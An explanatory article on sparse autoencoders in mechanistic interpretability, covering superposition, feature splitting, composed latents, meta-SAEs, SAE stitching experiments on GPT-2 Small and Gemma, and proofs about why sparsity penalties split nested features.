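# Feature Splitting in Sparse Autoencoders and Whether Learned Features Are Natural Kinds

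## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few simple parts from a long list. People can interpret many of these parts. For example, one becomes active on Arabic script and another on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. SAEs are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behavior from its internal computations.

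The features an SAE learns depend on how researchers train it. In feature splitting, the best-known case, a larger SAE learns several narrower features in place of one broad feature in a smaller SAE. The random initialization and the method of enforcing sparsity also affect which features an SAE learns. It is therefore unclear whether the features belong to the network being studied or result from the training method. Philosophers raise a similar question about scientific categories, and call a category a natural kind if it reflects the structure of the world rather than only the interests or methods of the classifier.

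### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model's state at one token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use to test many methods, the list has 768 entries. These entries define a point in 768-dimensional space, or the arrow from the origin to that point.

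In some layers, each entry of the vector is the output of a single neuron. Reading the vector by finding out what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a vision model in which one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model studied in the paper, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

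Elsewhere in a network, there is little point in asking what an individual entry of a vector means. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply a random linear transformation to all of a model's word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow. The model would compute the same outputs, but every entry of every vector would be different.

So researchers look for meaningful directions instead. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as if one fixed direction represented the change of gender. The arithmetic is less reliable than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*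 that a popular set of embeddings scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. It holds that a network represents a property of its input as a direction v in activation space, and the strength α of the property as the distance along that direction. When several properties are present, the activation is roughly their weighted sum:

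x ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

The properties may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, but the vector must be a linear function of the properties. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature of a network has this form, while in the weak version some features do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, whose representations lie around a circle. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is too loose for almost anything to refute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

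Whether a representation looks linear can also depend on how the researcher describes the property. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, on a network that had learned the board game Othello. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "yours". The activations encoded the whole board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by color.

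### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, 768 dimensions could hold only 768 features, which seems far too few for a model of language.

Superposition is possible partly because the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension n, even though at most n directions can be mutually perpendicular. It also requires sparsity, meaning that any one passage of text involves only a few of all the properties that text can have, so overlapping features are seldom active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the conditions as far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

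The smallest worked case, from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), stores two features in a single number. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. So h is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is 0, as it is when both are off. This happens with probability p², or one input in ten thousand for p = 0.01. At that probability, a readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear readout recovers half, however rare the features become. In general, superposition lets a network store more features, but they interfere with each other, and something nonlinear has to filter the interference out.

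Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such codes in training without having them built in. They trained small networks to represent five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

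Those networks were toy models whose designers had supplied the features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because they have other possible causes. For example, if two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular. Training can also favor a polysemantic neuron directly. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together and that each call for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favors the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

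### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that superposition does hold. Then behind the 768 numbers there is a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and the task is to get that list back. Ordinarily nobody can recover a long list from a short one, but sparsity sometimes makes it possible. An SAE attempts it in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

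Here x is the activation vector, with n entries, and f is a list of m numbers, with m usually much larger than n. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, the basic unit of an SAE. Latent i adds its decoder direction, column i of the matrix W_dec, to the reconstruction x̂, scaled by its activation fᵢ. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and m is the dictionary size. The b terms are constant offsets.

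Training adjusts the weights so as to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents, and λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Neither term measures whether the latents are meaningful or how the later layers of the network use x.

A case with two dimensions and three latents shows the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Let x = (1.9, 2.2), and let the decoder directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. Set the offsets to zero and let the encoder take the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 1.9, 2.2 and 2.9. If σ keeps only the largest value, then f = (0, 0, 2.9), and the reconstruction is 2.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.74, 2.32). The squared error is 0.16² + 0.12² = 0.04. The first two latents could have reconstructed x exactly, with f = (1.9, 2.2, 0). But if S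 is the sum of the activations and λ is 0.1, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.41, while the inexact one has a loss of 0.04 + 0.29 = 0.33. The sparser description has the lower loss, but the loss does not measure whether either description matches how the network works.

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. In the original kind, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and S is the sum of the activations, known as an L1 penalty. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but gradient descent can't minimize the count because it stays constant under most small changes to the weights and then jumps. The L1 penalty has two side effects. First, an SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every activation, so researchers usually fix the directions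 at length 1. Second, the penalty shrinks the activations of latents that should be active. In the example, with only the third latent on, the reconstruction is best at an activation of 2.9, but the loss is lowest at 2.85.

A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty because its σ keeps only the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, as in the example with k = 1. A variant, BatchTopK, shares the same budget across a batch of inputs, since some may need more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged; a threshold of 2.5 would give the same result in the example. Its loss does include a penalty on the number of active latents, and training substitutes an artificial slope for the one this count lacks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and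 colleagues, 2025) notes that the researcher cannot fix the resulting sparsity in advance and has to reach it by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute.

Three measurements recur in comparisons of SAEs:

- L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small has 98,304 latents and an L0 of about 44.
- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures: 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the total squared deviation of the activations from their mean.
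- Cosine similarity compares two decoder directions. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so that 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In the example the third direction has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second.

High explained variance at low L0 shows that an SAE describes the activations accurately using few active latents per input, but not that the description is the right one. The underlying difficulty, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is that there are no ground-truth labels to check the latents against.

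Bricken and colleagues had a reason to think that such a simple encoder might find parts that the network uses. Exact recovery of a sparse list is computationally intractable in general, and a more powerful search might find structure that the network itself could never access. An SAE's encoder has roughly the power of one ordinary layer, so the network's next layer could probably extract whatever the encoder can. This argument does not settle whether the network actually does so.

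### Latents and features

An SAE has latents by construction, but it is a further claim that a given latent corresponds to a feature of the network. This claim is easy to overlook because much of the literature uses "feature" for both the latent and the network's feature. Leask and colleagues distinguish the two terms, using "latent" for something the SAE has learned.

There is less agreement about what a feature is. One definition is a property of the input that humans can understand, such as being in French. Elhage and colleagues object that this would exclude a chemical structure that nobody yet understands, even if a network that predicts protein folding relies on it. A second definition is a direction in activation space. This is easy to work with, but a space has infinitely many directions. If "cat" and "car" each have one, then so does "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of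 features rather than another feature. The definition therefore needs a way to distinguish the basic directions from the rest. Barez and colleagues define a feature as any geometric structure in the activations, not just a direction, that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They add that such a structure may be only one of several that represent the same concept.

The third definition is the most demanding. It treats features as the primitives of the algorithm that the network runs, like the variables in a computer program. This comes closest to what people hope to get from reverse engineering a network, but it assumes there is one definite algorithm to recover. Elhage and colleagues instead defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

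These definitions can classify the same latent differently. Suppose a network represents an object's colour and shape separately, and its later layers use each independently. An SAE latent for "blue square" would be a feature under the first definition, because anyone can understand the property, and arguably under the second, because the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions is also a direction. It would not be a feature under the third, because "blue square" is not a primitive of the network's algorithm.

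### The hope for a complete list

Early work on SAEs suggested that scale might resolve these difficulties. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and saw broad latents split as the dictionary grew. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that the method would return if dictionary size were unlimited. A smaller dictionary would then be a coarse but not incorrect summary of these "true features", and its exact size would not matter much. They were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, though finding similar latents in a separately trained network inclined them towards the first view.

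Leask and colleagues later made this hope precise by calling a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if it has no rival versions, complete if it includes every feature that an explanation of the network needs, and atomic if none of its units divides into smaller ones. Each condition can fail while the others hold. Two training runs might return different lists, a larger dictionary might contain information that a smaller one lacks, or a unit might turn out to be a compound. Such failures would count against the SAE first, because the network could still have canonical units that this method misses. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether any exist.

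If canonical units exist and SAEs approach them, researchers who train larger and better SAEs are discovering a list of units that was already in the network. They are at least partly making the list if it keeps changing with the dictionary size, the random seed and the sparsity rule. The network might also only partly determine the list, so that some latents appear under every reasonable choice of method and others only under a few.

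## What larger dictionaries find

### From one base64 latent to many

The first well-studied case of feature splitting involved base64. In the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

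One of the three latents responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. Both predicted much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave far less weight to digits. This is probably because the tokenizer would have joined two neighboring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is unlikely to be followed by another. The third latent followed no obvious rule at first, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This led the researchers to decode the strings that activated it most, and they found stretches of ordinary text, which the top strings for the other two latents did not contain. The larger dictionary had separated base64 that encodes text from other base64, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

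Narrower latents can also make different words more likely. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384 latents, a latent for "the" in machine learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in text on gravitation and field theory raised that of "Lagrangian".

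In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. But the larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

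To test when such additions occur, the researchers gave the model a prompt ending in the name of a chemical element, took the five most active latents, had Claude describe what each responded to, and asked a person whether any description singled out that element. Elements that appear often in text almost always had a latent, while rare ones did not. The same pattern held for cities, animals and foods. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of its latents that ever fired. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million, because 65% of its latents never fired in a test on ten million tokens.

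These searches show which concepts have a latent of their own, but a concept without one may still be present in the reconstruction. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had extracted. They also pointed out that several latents can jointly specify a concept. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State could together identify New York City. Finding out whether a larger dictionary contains new information requires measuring what its latents contribute to the reconstruction.

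In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. Some latents recurred almost unchanged in the larger dictionaries, some split into narrower topics, and some had little in common with any in the smaller dictionaries. But the number of active latents per abstract also rose from 16 to 64 as the dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 9,216 latents, so size alone may not explain the differences.

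### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of dictionary size. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with the same text and sparsity penalty, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. L0 rose from 35 to 42 over the first two doublings and then stayed between 42 and 44. Mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

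They then compared the dictionaries by moving latents from one to another, a method they call SAE stitching. Each latent in these SAEs computes its activation independently of the others, so a researcher can move it to another SAE without retraining.

For example, suppose x = (1, 1) and the small dictionary has a single latent with direction (1, 0) and activation 1. It reconstructs x as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent with direction (0, 1) and activation 1 makes the reconstruction exact. Adding a second copy of the first latent gives (2, 0) and raises the error to 2, because the sum counts the same component twice. A latent that lowers the error therefore adds something the small dictionary lacked, while one that raises it probably duplicates something already there.

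Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used the decoder directions as a guide:

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller one.
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, call the latent novel. Otherwise call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one by one.
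4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that it resembles at or above the threshold, and swap each connected group for its counterpart.

These steps turn the smaller SAE into the larger one. The researchers chose a similarity threshold of 0.7 after adding each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one individually. Latents below the threshold tended to lower the error, and those above it tended to raise it.

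In this first doubling, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match. Adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two SAEs, though it also increased the number of active latents. The other 879 latents correspond to at most 768 old ones. By this measure, most of the extra capacity went to new directions rather than to finer versions of old ones. Retraining alone would not produce so many new directions, since 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 between dictionaries of the same size.

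One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher when this latent is active than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher. The same pattern holds on average across all 657 novel latents. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, since it does especially badly on inputs where the missing latents would have fired. If larger dictionaries only divided old latents more finely, there would be no reason to expect so many new latents to lower the error when added without removing old ones.

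The 0.7 threshold is less reliable than the error test it is based on. If a latent for "blue square" points midway between perpendicular directions for "blue" and "square", its similarity to each is 1/√2, or 0.71, so it barely counts as a match. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it counts as novel even if the smaller dictionary has all three parts. Likewise, if three perpendicular latents replace one broad latent that points along their average, all three count as novel. Some of the 657 may therefore be splits or combinations. The threshold also doesn't hold in general. When Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the error test gave a threshold of 0.4.

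Swapping the reconstruction latents almost always reduced the number of active latents, so the larger dictionary seems to represent much the same information with fewer latents at a time. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Leask and colleagues report that swaps lower the error on average, but also that they generally raise it. Both could be true if a minority of swaps lower the error by a large amount.

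### Latents made from other latents

Some of the connected groups did not fit the usual account of splitting, because one latent from the larger dictionary closely resembled several from the smaller one, as if it had combined them.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first was a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 directions. They trained the meta-SAE to reconstruct each direction using about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

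The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These meta-latents are directions that the latent shares with other latents through meaning, spelling or association. They are not parts of a definition, since Californian cities are not part of what Android is.

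The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE, retrained the encoder, and lost only a little accuracy. This is their most direct evidence that latents in a large dictionary can be combinations of latents from a small one, because the small SAE learned its directions from the network's activations, not from the large dictionary.

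They also tested whether a latent can be identified from its meta-latents. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and had to choose that latent from five descriptions. It was right 73% of the time across 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The descriptions clearly carry information, but the test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. The model had to distinguish a latent for Einstein from, say, one for a punctuation mark, rather than from one for Niels Bohr. GPT-4o-mini had also written each meta-latent's description from a set of latents that included the one it had to identify, which may have helped it choose correctly.

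### What the other 45% could be

The meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. This is far more than chance would give, since in 768 dimensions the four best matches to a random vector among 2,304 other random vectors would capture only about 5% of it. But about 45% of the variance remains unexplained. If the directions average out to nearly zero, a typical latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) to its reconstruction, and the missing part of a direction of length 1 has a length of about 0.67. The Einstein latent is then roughly a sum of shared parts plus another vector almost as long.

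That remainder might be further shared parts that four active meta-latents could not cover, imprecision from training, or something specific to Einstein. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so "famous", "German" and "scientist" add up to the same direction for both men. The difference between them has to come from other parts, such as the capital E, or from the remainder. If it comes from the remainder, the latent is partly a compound and partly a unit of its own.

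A higher percentage wouldn't settle the matter either. Any 768 perpendicular directions can rebuild every vector in the space exactly, which doesn't show that every vector is a compound of those particular directions. The meta-SAE result is interesting because the decomposition uses few parts and people can interpret them. But the shared directions could have another explanation. Bricken and colleagues suggested that features lie close together when they have similar effects on the model's output. If the features for different physicists have mostly similar effects, their directions will have a large component in common, and a meta-SAE will find a "scientist" meta-latent even if the network never builds "Einstein" from "scientist" and other parts.

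The meta-SAE shows that many latents in a large dictionary aren't independent of one another. This undermines the assumption that they are atomic, but it doesn't show that they are only compounds or that the meta-latents are the true atoms.

### Why the latents do not form a tree

A growing dictionary can thus split a latent, add one for something it had missed, or combine several old latents into a new one. If only the first two happened, the latents would form a tree. A small dictionary would list the main branches and a large one the twigs, and some branches would appear late because they are rare in the text. Each twig would belong to exactly one branch, so a researcher could recover the small dictionary by grouping the latents of the large one, and dictionary size would only set the level of detail.

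Composition does not fit this picture because a combined latent has more than one parent. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents and activate two for each object, while a larger one could learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and activate only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. "Blue square" descends from both "blue" and "square", so grouping the nine latents by color or by shape recovers only that attribute. The nine also contain no information that the six lacked.

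Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023. They linked latents across successive dictionaries by how similarly they activated, and found that latents "both split and merge", so the structure was more complex than a tree. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. A latent for "the" in physics looks like a split when compared with a small dictionary that has only a latent for "the", but like a combination if that dictionary also has a latent for physics. Whether a latent counts as split, novel or composed therefore depends on which dictionary it is compared with.

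A combined latent may still correspond to something the network uses. Bricken and colleagues thought that the network was probably responsible for some of the many latents for "the", rather than the pressure for sparsity alone. If the network represented "the" and physics separately, their effects on the next word would add up, making both words that follow "the" and words common in physics more likely. Representing "the" in physics text separately allows a sharper prediction.

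To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to experiment on the network itself, for example by changing one narrow latent and checking whether its effect differs from its siblings' effects in the way their descriptions predict. Shi and colleagues found no study that establishes distinct causal roles for the latents in a reported split in GPT-2 Small. Splitting alone also cannot show how the network organizes its concepts, because, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues, dictionary learning splits hierarchies whether or not the network encodes them.

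### Evidence from larger models

The stitching results come from GPT-2 Small and one pair of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, and the meta-SAE results come from GPT-2 Small alone. Both models are small by current standards, and Leask and colleagues note that they did not study dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Later work offers less direct evidence about their findings.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents within each of three Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, of about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, by mean squared activation. The top 16,000 latents from the largest dictionary reconstructed the model's activations better than the smallest dictionary did, and the top 16,000 from the middle dictionary did best. Peter and Søgaard suggest splitting as the likely reason, because a fixed number of latents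 covers less when a larger dictionary divides one latent's role among several. But they did not measure splitting directly, and they allowed more active latents in the larger dictionaries.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests that splitting may also explain why a smaller share of latents passed its tests in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, than in Gemma 2 9B, whose dictionary was half the size. The study scored latents one at a time from the network's weights, so if several latents share the role of one latent, each receives only a fraction of the score. But the models differ as well as the dictionary sizes, so the comparison cannot show that splitting was the cause.

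Splitting would also affect anyone who wants a single latent to detect a broad property. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent for punctuation in general remains, although the general category may be the one that matters to the network's behavior. Leask and colleagues tried to predict properties such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review from a single latent in each GPT-2 dictionary. Across eight datasets, accuracy had no consistent trend with dictionary size, and the best size depended on the property. They advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

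## Why sparsity splits features, and whether splitting stops

### One latent for two properties

The loss that SAEs minimise can produce splitting and composition by itself, however the network organises its concepts. Take again the imagined network that represents three colors and three shapes. Suppose that the six properties have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that every object has one color and one shape, each at strength 1. The activation for a blue square is then the sum of two directions:

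x = blue + square

A dictionary with one latent per property reconstructs x = blue + square exactly with two activations of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with one latent per combination has nine latents, including one for blue squares whose direction is (blue + square)/√2, where dividing by √2 makes its length 1. That latent alone reconstructs x exactly with an activation of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the nine-latent dictionary's loss is 29% lower, even though it reveals nothing new about the network.

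Similarly, when two latents with different directions fire together, replacing them with one combined latent lowers the total activation, because the sum of two vectors with different directions is shorter than their lengths added together. If two properties have strengths a and b, and their directions have a cosine similarity of c, the combined latent needs an activation of √(a² + b² + 2abc) instead of a + b. For n perpendicular properties of strength 1, the total activation falls from n to √n, so the proportional reduction is greater for larger combinations.

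Other sparsity rules have the same effect. In the example, a penalty on the number of active latents falls from 2 to 1. In a TopK SAE, a combined latent frees one of the k places for another latent. A lemma in *C2R* (2026) shows that, for two latents and equally good reconstruction, both L1 and TopK favor splitting over an arrangement in which each latent keeps its own perpendicular direction. The lemma compares possible arrangements, so it doesn't show that training finds the favored one in a dictionary of thousands of latents.

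Till (2024) used this argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* to explain the many latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues had found. If the network represents "the" and mathematical prose separately, a latent for their combination reduces total activation whenever both are present. A larger dictionary has room for rarer combinations, such as "the" in topology, so its latents look like finer versions of those in the smaller dictionary. The same pressure would also produce combined latents like those Leask and colleagues found with meta-SAEs, such as the one for Einstein.

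Till pointed out that combinations can crowd out rare features. Suppose a dictionary has room for three latents, and the network has two features that often occur together and a third that is rare. With λ = 0.1 and all strengths equal to 1, a latent for the pair lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time the pair occurs. Having no latent for the third feature raises the loss by about 0.9 each time it occurs, which is the error of 1 minus the penalty its latent would have added. Using the third latent for the pair therefore gives a lower loss if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the third feature. So a feature could be missing from a small dictionary because combinations of common features have taken up the space.

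### Experiments with known features

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested whether training produces such combinations. It used two sets of two features, with one feature from each set in every input. The network stored all four features in two dimensions, with the members of each set pointing in opposite directions. In five training runs at one setting, only one SAE found even one original feature. The other four learned only combinations, and they did so more cleanly when the two features in an input varied independently in strength.

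This test was unusually favorable to combinations. Two sets of two features give four features and four possible pairings, so representing the pairings required no extra latents. If every input contains a pair, the pairs are also arguably the natural units of the data. The researchers therefore made three quarters of the inputs contain only one feature, but the SAEs still did not reliably recover the original four. They expected recovery to be easier with larger sets, where the number of pairings grows much faster than the number of features and each pairing becomes rare.

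Splitting can also lower the loss when there is nothing to combine. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. For every penalty weight up to about 7, 1,000 latents with randomly constructed directions achieve a lower total of error and sparsity penalty than the best two latents. This result doesn't depend on a particular sample of points, so more data would not change it. The clouds contain no finer categories for the extra latents to represent.

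### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both stay intact

Colors and shapes can vary independently, but many concepts are nested. For example, every labrador is a dog. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs and a "labrador" latent that fires only on labradors.

The proof sets the encoder aside and asks which activations and decoder directions would minimise the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of the activations. The activations must not be negative, and the directions must have length 1. At a minimum, no small change can lower the loss, and this restricts how the latents can relate to one another. Let θ_dj be the angle between the directions of latents d and j, and let uⱼ be the activation of latent j divided by its average over all inputs. Then for every latent d,

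(1 − cos θ_d1, 1 − cos θ_d2, …) ∈ convex hull of {(u₁, u₂, …) on inputs where d is off}

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For a single pair of latents, the hull is an interval, so 1 − cos θ_dj must lie between the smallest and largest values that uⱼ takes while d is off.

Let d be "dog" and j be "labrador". When "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the interval contains only 0. The condition then holds only if cos θ = 1, meaning that the two latents have the same direction.

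A sparse autoencoder can lower the activation of "dog" by ε on every labrador and tilt the "labrador" direction slightly towards "dog" to make up for it, without changing the reconstruction. The activation of "labrador" rises by only about ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions, so the total activation falls by about ε(1 − cos θ). This would not work for "blue" and "square", because squares also come in other colors. Tilting "square" towards "blue" would add a little blue to every red square, and the "blue" latent could not remove it because its activation can't be negative.

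A dictionary can avoid the problem by splitting "dog" into a separate latent for each breed. It can also keep a "dog" latent that fires only on dogs whose breed has no latent, which is called absorption and has a separate proof. In Dorrell's account these are the same solution, because "dog, but none of the listed breeds" is one more category that excludes the others. If the dictionary has no "labrador" latent, the optimal "dog" direction tilts towards the "labrador" direction, even if the network stores the two perpendicular to each other. So a broad latent in a small dictionary may already mix the broad feature with narrower ones.

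### The test on GPT-2 Small

Dorrell checked the condition on a publicly available SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with a collection of English web pages. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of the test tokens, which gives roughly 14 million ordered pairs, and none of these pairs violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, again without a violation. A limited search for violations among larger sets of latents also found none.

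The pairwise test is easy to pass, so these numbers are less impressive than they sound. 1 − cos θ is never more than 2, while a latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens, always with equal strength, has a u of 200 whenever it is on. It therefore needs to fire only once while the other latent is off. In practice, the test detects strict nesting, in which one latent never fires without the other. The result shows that this SAE has no strictly nested pairs among the latents tested, as the theory predicts, but it does not show that training reached an optimum.

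The same SAE did have violations on data unlike its training data, including French and German Wikipedia and computer code, but none on English Wikipedia. For example, one latent responds to stray spaces in ordinary prose and another to islands and beaches, and they never fired together on the web pages. On Python code, the first fires on indentation generally and the second only within nested indentation, so the pair is strictly nested. When applied to other layers of GPT-2 Small, the SAE had 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6 and three at layer 10, but none at the neighboring layers 7 and 9.

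These comparisons show that the test can fail, which makes the clean result on the training data more informative. They also show that a dictionary is fitted to a particular body of text. Two latents that exclude each other on one kind of text can be nested on another, even with the same network and SAE.

### One latent for every ray

The convex-hull condition compares a dictionary with slight variations of itself. The colors and shapes pass the pairwise test as six separate latents, since squares occur without blue and blue occurs without squares, yet the nine combinations have a lower loss. Whether adding latents would help is a separate matter, and Dorrell derives a condition for that too. Another latent cannot lower the loss of a locally optimal dictionary if, on every input,

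‖x − x̂‖ ≤ λ

In the color example, suppose that most inputs contain no object, so the constant offset stays near zero. With a penalty of 2λ per unit of activation, each active latent in the six-latent dictionary fires at 1 − λ rather than 1. The reconstruction of a blue square therefore falls short by λ along two perpendicular directions. The total error has length 1.41λ, which is above the limit of λ, so another latent would help. In the nine-latent dictionary, the single active latent falls short by λ along one direction, which is exactly at the limit, so splitting stops.

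Splitting stops at nine because every property in the example has the same strength. Suppose another picture has blue at strength 2 and square at strength 1. Representing it with the separate "blue" and "square" latents takes a total activation of 3. Using the "blue square" latent together with "blue" takes 2.41, and a new latent pointing straight at the picture takes 2.24. Each new ratio of blue to square has a different latent that represents it with the least total activation.

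With unlimited latents, the best dictionary needs only one active latent per input, which points from the offset to that input. Inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the offset, and inputs within λ of the offset need none. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss has one latent for each ray needed to cover the remaining inputs. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, only four became active, one for each arm.

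For a language model, this endpoint would be close to a lookup table. In two published protocols, Shi and colleagues list 500 million tokens as the training data for a single Gemma 2 2B dictionary. If nearly every token's activation lies on its own ray, the limit could be hundreds of millions of latents, each specific to one token in one context, and nobody would call these the network's concepts. The guarantee that training cannot get stuck in a worse solution requires even more latents, at least N(N + 1)/2 for N inputs, or more than 10¹⁷ here.

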